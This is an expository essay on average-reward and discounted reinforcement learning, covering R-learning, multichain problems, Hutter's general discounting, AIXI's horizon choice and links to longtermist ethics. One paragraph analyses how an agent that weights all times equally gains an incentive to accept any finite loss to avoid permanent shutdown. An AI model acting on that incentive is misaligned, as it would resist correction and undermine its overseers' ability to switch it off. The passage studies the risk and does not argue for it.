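The designer could also get a single number by using the discounted value from the robot's starting state. Naik and colleagues reject this because it gives too much importance to the early part of an agent's life. That is a good objection if γ is only a tool for learning. But if the designer does care more about early rewards, she wants that extra weight, and the identity gives her no reason to change her mind.

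### Learning an average

Anton Schwartz introduced R-learning, the first reinforcement learning method for average reward, in 1993. The agent keeps an estimate of g and a table of numbers Q(s, a). Each number estimates how far total reward will exceed the average if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe the method, which repeats these steps:

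1. Take the action with the highest Q in the present state, or occasionally another action in order to explore.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Calculate the error r − g + (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a).
4. Add a small fraction α of this error to Q(s, a).
5. If the action was not exploratory, add a small fraction β of r + (highest Q in s′) − (highest Q in s) − g to the estimate of g.

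Suppose the estimate of g is 1 and the best action in the current state has a Q of 6. Taking it brings a reward of 3 and leads to a state whose highest Q is 5. The error is 3 − 1 + 5 − 6 = 1, so with α = 0.1, the Q of 6 rises to 6.1. The expression in step 5 is then 3 + 5 − 6.1 − 1 = 0.9, so with β = 0.01, the estimate of g rises to 1.009. Subtracting g at every step stops the Q values from growing without limit. Ordinary methods use discounting for this purpose. A known weakness of R-learning is that the designer has to choose both α and β.

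Average-reward methods are also harder to analyse than discounted ones, because the guarantee that each round of updates shrinks the largest error holds only for γ below 1. Recent work has partly removed this disadvantage.

Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, study an agent that knows all the rewards and probabilities and repeatedly updates its value estimate for every state. They measure error by the gap between the largest and smallest errors across states, because adding a constant to every value doesn't affect the choice of action. Earlier work had suggested that this error might shrink ever more slowly when γ is 1, but they prove that it shrinks geometrically if the optimal policy is unique and always settles into the same group of states.

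In *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) present an average-reward method for evaluating a fixed policy from samples. If a standard measure of the problem's difficulty rises tenfold, the method needs about 100 times as many samples, the same increase as for discounted methods. Most comparable average-reward methods needed about 10,000 times as many. The main version requires two independent runs of the process, but another version needs only one.

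Finding a good policy takes more data than evaluating one. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) analyses a method that estimates how good each action is and then shifts probability towards the better ones. The number of samples depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. With 100 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 50 steps, the main factor in the sample requirement falls from 125 million for the best earlier method to 15 million. The new bound also contains a factor for how differently policies divide their time between states, which could cancel some of this reduction. Halving the permitted error still requires four times as many samples.

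Arda and Eryilmaz prove that no method can evaluate the actions with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. But they assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, so their agent can always recover from a mistake.

### States that cannot be left

Many real decisions are irreversible. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that damages its own parts. A problem is multichain if a policy can settle into more than one separate group of states, depending on where it starts or on chance.

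Suppose a robot on a plateau earns 1 per step. It can descend into a valley for a single reward of 50, but it will then earn 0.9 per step forever. No single g describes both places, so the robot needs a gain g(s) for each state and an extra equation:

g(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

This equation rules out any action that lowers the expected long-run average. Descending would reduce that average from 1 to 0.9, so the robot stays on the plateau, however large the single reward. The ordinary Bellman equation, with g(s) in place of g, then determines the choice among the remaining actions.

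Yu and Heidt's method learns a policy for problems of this kind in four stages:

1. Divide the states into regions within which the agent can move around indefinitely, plus states that it only passes through.
2. Learn the best average reward within each region.
3. Learn whether to stay in each region or leave it for another.
4. Combine these choices into one policy.

They prove that the estimated gains almost surely converge to the correct values, and that after a finite time the policy has the highest possible average reward from every state. They believe their methods are the first to achieve this in general multichain problems without knowing the rewards and probabilities or using discounting as an intermediate step.

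But the agent must know in advance which states each action can lead to. It may also need several runs, because once it goes down into the valley it can't collect more data about the plateau. An agent that gets only one run in an unknown environment can't make such mistakes safely, as a robot in a simulator can.

Jongmin Lee and Ernest Ryu's method also handles multichain problems but seeks only the best policy within a restricted class. According to Arda and Eryilmaz, the number of samples it needs grows with the sixth power of the inverse of the permitted error, so halving that error takes 64 times as many samples.

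### Equal weights and the far future

Average reward weights every step equally, but most longtermists would find it inadequate on its own because, like Chichilnisky's limit term, it is zero for any future that ends. In a Markov decision process, extinction is a state with zero reward that the process never leaves. If the yearly risk of extinction stays above some positive minimum under every policy, extinction is eventually certain and every policy has an average reward of zero.

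Bias optimality gives longtermists much more of what they want. When g is zero, the bias is the expected undiscounted total reward. Suppose each year of survival is worth 1, and a policy can cut the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected total rises from 500 to 1,000, so a bias-optimal agent would give up to 500 to make the change. An agent with γ = 0.95 would give up only about 0.36. The bias-optimal agent's choice is consistent with the additivity, impartiality and risk neutrality that the direct argument for longtermism assumes.

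If permanent safety is possible, the gain becomes decisive again. A policy that reaches permanent safety with probability P and then earns 1 a year has a gain of P. Raising P by one in a million therefore outweighs any finite loss along the way. Longtermists who accept fanaticism can accept this result, but others would need to limit how much the long run can outweigh.

The same priority creates a safety problem for AI systems. If being switched off means zero reward forever, and staying on means a positive average, then an agent that maximises average reward should accept any finite loss of reward to lower the chance of a permanent shutdown. Weighting all times equally removes the protection that safety researchers hope to get from short horizons.

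The theory also doesn't apply to a civilisation that keeps growing. With finitely many states and actions there is a largest possible reward, so the yearly total cannot rise forever as settlers spread through space. A model of endless growth needs infinitely many states, which Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover. The theorem's conclusion can fail in such models, as in Hutter's example of a single reward worth (k−1)/k if collected in cycle k. The best time to collect it is the fifth cycle at γ = 0.95 and about the hundredth at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the best time gets later without limit, so no policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, even though the reward never exceeds 1.

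## Agents with no fixed end in unknown environments

Hutter's agent can collect a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if it acts in cycle k. If every cycle counts equally, it has no best time to act. An agent that will run for exactly m cycles should wait until cycle m. As m grows without limit, so does the wait, and an agent that never stops running never acts and earns nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

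### Rankings with no best plan

The ranking is sound in this case, since every plan has a definite value and we can compare any two. But for every plan in which the agent acts, there is a better one.

The economist David Gale posed a similar problem about eating a cake over endless time. To illustrate it with an invented formula, suppose that eating a share c of the cake in one day is worth c/(1+c), so each extra mouthful on the same day adds less. Eating the whole cake today is worth ½. Spreading it evenly over N days is worth N/(N+1), or 0.9 for nine days and 0.99 for 99. We can improve any plan that allots different amounts to two days by evening them out. The only plan we can't improve this way allots the same amount to every day forever, and that amount has to be zero.

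In a puzzle from 2004 by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which matters far more to her than any amount of apple. He could offer the slices one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, finishing within an hour. One more slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so taking it is better whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way every time, she takes infinitely many slices and is expelled.

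One response is to accept any plan that comes close enough to the best possible value. With a tolerance of 1%, Hutter's agent can act in cycle 100, and the cake can last 99 days. The tolerance is arbitrary, and the method works only if value has an upper limit. The community whose grain grows by 5% a year has no such limit, because waiting another 15 years always more than doubles the benefit.

Eve could also commit herself in advance to stopping after a million slices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that a perfectly rational agent who can bind herself can avoid a sure loss, and that one who can't may suffer the loss without having chosen irrationally. But the ability to commit doesn't determine which number Eve should choose, since a million and one slices would be better than a million.

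Discounting also determines the date. With γ = 0.95, the best plan for the cake is to eat about 23% on the first day, eat less on each later day, and finish it on the ninth. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives conditions under which a best policy always exists: rewards stay within fixed limits, the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions in each cycle, and the weights of all cycles add up to a finite total. Rewards far enough in the future then make almost no difference, so a series of ever better plans can't approach a plan that is much worse than all of them.

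Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace discounted reward with a broader condition, that the utility function is continuous, and prove that a best policy then exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. A designer could meet this condition without discounting, for instance by weighting the first million cycles equally and ignoring the rest. Hutter's agent violates both this condition and Pitis's horizon continuity, because the value of acting later and later doesn't approach the value of never acting. Eve's problem also violates continuity, because no finite number of her choices determines whether she will be expelled.

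### Weights that follow the agent's age

In Hutter's general discounting, each cycle k has its own permanent weight γₖ, which keeps the agent time-consistent, and the weights have a finite total. In cycle k, the agent values its future at

Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + ...) / Γₖ

where Γₖ is the total weight of all cycles from k onwards.

Hutter recommends quadratic weights, which fall with the square of the date. The version γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)) is easy to work with:

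1. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1).
2. When we add the weights from cycle k onwards, everything cancels except the first 1/k, so Γₖ = 1/k.
3. The weight left after another h cycles is 1/(k+h).
4. This is half of 1/k when h = k.

An agent of age 20 therefore gives half its remaining weight to the next 20 cycles, and an agent of age 1,000 gives half to the next 1,000. Hutter compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

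| Weights | γₖ | Half-weight horizon at age 100 | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95ᵏ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Sub-geometric | e^(−√k)/√k | About 14 | About 139 | About 1,390 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | About 10⁴ | About 10⁸ | About 10¹² |

A young agent with quadratic weights is very impatient. If it is offered a single reward from birth, worth (k−1)/k when collected in the offer's kth cycle, it acts in cycle 2 and gets only ½, while an agent with γ = 0.95 waits until cycle 5 and gets 0.8. If the same offer begins when the quadratic agent is 1,000 cycles old, that agent waits until the offer's 23rd cycle and gets about 0.96.

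Growing horizons also complicate the calculations. With quadratic weights, the discount factor from one cycle to the next at age k is k/(k+2), which is 0.95 at age 38 and 0.99 at age 198, and approaches 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that when this factor approaches 1, the usual round of value updates is no longer guaranteed to shrink errors by a fixed proportion. Its remedy is to stop raising the factor after a chosen date. Freezing it at 0.99 would keep the guarantee, but would also fix the agent's half-weight horizon at about 69 cycles for the rest of its life.

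### When average and discounted value agree

The previous section connected discounted value and average reward by assuming that an agent settles into fixed long-run shares of time in each state. Hutter's theorem needs no such assumption. It compares two limits for a single endless sequence of rewards:

- The average value is the limit of (r₁ + ... + rₘ)/m as m grows.
- The discounted value is the limit of Vₖ as the agent's age k grows.

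If rewards stay within fixed bounds, the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and both limits exist, then the limits are equal. This holds for every sequence of rewards, however complicated the environment that produced it.

We can see why by treating the falling weights as a stack of flat layers. The first layer covers only cycle k, the second covers cycles k to k+1, the third covers k to k+2, and so on. The heights of the layers covering a cycle add up to that cycle's weight. Each layer weights its cycles equally, so Vₖ is a mixture of ordinary averages. When the layers with most of the weight are long enough, their averages are all close to the long-run average.

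With geometric discounting, most of the weight always falls on a short stretch of upcoming rewards, so the discounted value Vₖ may not converge as k grows. For example, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ... have an average of ½. But with weights normalized to sum to 1, Vₖ is 1/(1+γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1+γ) when it is 0. At γ = 0.95, it alternates forever between about 0.513 and 0.487.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric Vₖ | Quadratic Vₖ | Near-harmonic Vₖ |
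|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | ½ | Alternates | ½ | ½ |
| Runs of 1s and 0s of length 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ½ | Swings between 0 and 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | Swings between ⅓ and ⅔ | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between ⅓ and ⅔ | ½ |

In general, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted limit exists whenever the long-run average does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so each limit exists whenever the other does.

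The requirement that weights never rise is essential. If every odd cycle had a weight of zero, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ... would have a discounted value of zero but an average of ½.

### AIXI and the choice of horizon

AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, updates the probabilities as it learns, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but researchers use AIXI as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI's definition still requires someone to specify a time horizon or discounting scheme.

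Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called this the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He considered several options:

- A fixed lifetime m gives the right answer if we know m, but how long we run an agent often depends on how well it performs.
- Geometric weights suit an agent with a constant chance of surviving each cycle, but they bring in an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ).
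- A horizon proportional to age needs no fixed time scale, but it limits the agent's foresight from the beginning.
- Universal weights set γₖ at 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function.
- An infinite horizon weights all cycles equally.

Hutter favoured the universal weights because the designer can reproduce more impatient behaviour by making the rewards shrink faster. However, nobody can compute K(k) in general. The weights also rise and fall over time, since a short program can output 10¹⁰⁰ but not most numbers near 10⁵⁰. The theorem about average and discounted value therefore doesn't cover them, and it would be hard to defend them as a view about when welfare matters.

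He rejected the simple infinite horizon with an example headed "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent earns nothing while it works, but after s days of work it can take s² days of holiday, each worth 1. If it will live for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn only about 73. The best first period of work grows with the agent's lifetime, so as the lifetime grows without limit, the agent never stops working.

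Quadratic weights avoid this outcome. At age k, the agent can work for about √k days and then rest for about k days. The work takes up about 1/√k of the remaining weight, a share that shrinks to zero as the agent ages. The discounted value of the best policy therefore approaches 1, and by Hutter's theorem its long-run average does too. With γ = 0.95, the best repeated pattern is five days of work and 25 days of rest, which averages only 0.83 at any age.

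Newer work on universal agents still often uses a fixed γ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent called AIQI and bounds how far it falls short of the best policy. The shortfall in any cycle is at most the error made in that cycle plus γ times the expected shortfall in the next. Errors further ahead therefore add less and less to the bound, whereas they would all count in full if γ were 1.

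### Limiting the total reward

Another option is to drop the discount weights and restrict the environments. The Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of machine intelligence, adds up an agent's performance across all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, with more weight on simpler ones. The undiscounted total in each environment is therefore finite, so the designer doesn't need a discount factor.

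In these environments, the plain sum satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if streams can have the higher of two utility levels in infinitely many periods.

If the total reward is at most 1, an endless future can't stay good, because its rewards must fade towards zero. Even a constant reward of 0.001 per cycle exceeds the limit after 1,000 cycles. A designer who wanted to represent a flourishing civilisation that never ends would have to scale down the rewards for its later centuries, which brings back the unequal weights in another form.

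The restriction also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Hutter's example is a permitted environment because its single reward of (k−1)/k keeps the total below 1. An agent that weights all its cycles equally still has no best time to act in it.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to explore, and some mistakes are permanent. Leike discusses an example of Hutter's in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to "hell", with a reward of 0. In one possible environment, action α leads to hell and β to heaven, and in the other it is the reverse. The agent can't learn which environment it is in before choosing.

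Leike measures failure by regret, the undiscounted reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy for its actual environment. After m cycles, an agent that always starts with α has a regret of m in one environment and none in the other. An agent that picks its first action by tossing a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. No discount rate helps, because the agent cannot tell the two environments apart until it has taken its first action, which it cannot undo.

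An agent can fail in this way and still satisfy guarantees about long-run learning. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its future approaches the best value still available to it. An agent in hell meets this standard because it can no longer do any better.

AIXI can fall short even of this standard. An agent that maximises expected reward may try an unpromising path several times, decide that its current reward is good enough, and stop exploring. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau that, for any such agent, there is a computable environment in which a better path opens after the agent has stopped exploring, and it then misses half of the maximum reward in every cycle. Unlucky initial beliefs can make this worse, because an agent that starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine leads to hell may never test that belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*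 (2025) also reports that AIXI needn't converge on optimal behaviour, and that adding exploration such as Thompson sampling can help.

In Leike's version, Thompson sampling repeats three steps:

1. Pick one possible environment at random, using the agent's present probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the probabilities using what happened.

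Leike proves that this agent's expected shortfall approaches zero in any countable class of environments that includes the true one. The agent must explore for a whole horizon because, if it gave up sooner, it could miss a reward that takes patience to reach but still comes early enough to matter.

Exploration therefore takes much longer when the horizon grows rapidly. At age 10,000, exploring for one half-weight horizon takes 10,000 cycles with quadratic weights, which equals the agent's whole life so far. With the sub-geometric weights in the table, it takes about 139 cycles. Leike cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore showing that if the horizon grows in proportion to age, no policy without random choices can bring its average shortfall to zero in every computable environment.

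Stronger guarantees are possible if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the future value an agent loses by following even the worst policy before switching to the best one shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. He proves that an agent's regret per cycle then approaches zero if the agent is asymptotically optimal on average, its discount weights are always positive and never rise, and its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Regret weights every cycle equally, so in these environments an agent that discounts can match the best undiscounted average.

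Whether an environment counts as recoverable depends on the discount weights. If an agent with γ = 0.95 takes 100 cycles to recover from a mistake, those cycles carry more than 99% of the total weight of its future, whatever its age. With sub-geometric weights, they carry about 39% at age 10,000 and 5% at age one million.

A young agent can make short-sighted choices even when it knows the environment. The robot on the plateau, described in the previous section, earns 1 per cycle but can descend for a single reward of 50 and then earn 0.9 forever. With quadratic weights, descending in cycle k gains 49/(k(k+1)) and loses 0.1/(k+1), so it is worthwhile when k is below 490. A newly built robot therefore descends at once, and it has been in the valley for hundreds of cycles by the time its horizon is long enough that it would have refused.

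Death raises a further difficulty, because some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop making predictions. Researchers have often treated this as a chance that the agent will die and receive zero reward from then on. Wyeth and Hutter describe an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, while a dangerous one has a 50% chance of killing the agent each time and otherwise gives 2. If rewards in successive cycles are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, and always choosing the dangerous one ⅔.

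Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes safety worth −2 and danger −⅓, so the agent prefers the action that will probably kill it. In a world that never ends, subtracting the same number from every reward wouldn't change which policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a failed prediction means death. They suggest that a failed prediction could instead be treated as complete ignorance about what happens next, which wouldn't require the designer to put a value on a life that ends early.

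### Rewards that keep growing

All these guarantees assume that rewards stay within fixed limits. Leike remarks that unbounded rewards lead to many pathological problems, and cites Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.

The more patient the evaluator, the more slowly rewards must grow for their weighted total to be finite. Geometric weights give a finite total for any reward that grows like a power of time, including the t³ growth of a civilisation expanding through space. Quadratic weights give an infinite total even if the reward in cycle k is just k, because the weighted rewards are then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. With near-harmonic weights, the total is infinite even if rewards grow only in proportion to k^0.1. A finite total for t³ growth requires weights that fall faster than 1/t⁴.

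Exponential growth brings back the endless postponement that a γ of 0.95 prevented in the growing grain example. With quadratic weights, the weighted benefit of eating the grain falls for about the first 40 years, then rises without limit. Waiting 206 years is better than eating at once, and waiting 207 is better still, so there is again no best date.

### How far an ageing agent is from impartiality

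Quadratic weights never satisfy finite anonymity. Moving a unit of value from cycle a to a later cycle b always lowers the total, by exactly

1/(a(a+1)) − 1/(b(b+1))

At the agent's birth, the first cycle has half of the total weight, and everything after cycle 1,000 has about 0.1%. That is very little, though more than the 0.005% that a constant discount rate of 1% would leave.

The bias depends on when the count begins. If we apply the weights to human history, with one cycle per year, welfare at various distances from today has these weights relative to welfare now:

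| Weights | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, now in year 1 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Quadratic, now in year 100 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Quadratic, now in year 200,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.028 |
| Constant rate of 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | Below 10⁻⁴³²⁰ |

A longtermist could accept the third row for almost any decision about the next few thousand years, but she would have to explain why the age of our species should determine how much later welfare matters. A designer who started the count when an AI system was switched on would get something close to the first row. The choice of starting date therefore largely determines the weight given to later welfare, as the choice of γ does in ordinary discounting.

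As the agent ages, its weights for today and for any fixed number of cycles ahead become almost equal, but its bias against dates many times its own age doesn't fade. A cycle at ten times its present age always has about a hundredth of the present cycle's weight. Near-harmonic weights bring this fraction close to a tenth, but no scheme with a finite total can do much better. Suppose the weights never rise and, from some date on, fall by no more than a factor of ten whenever the date increases tenfold. Then each tenfold stretch of time after that date has at least some fixed amount of weight, so the total is infinite.
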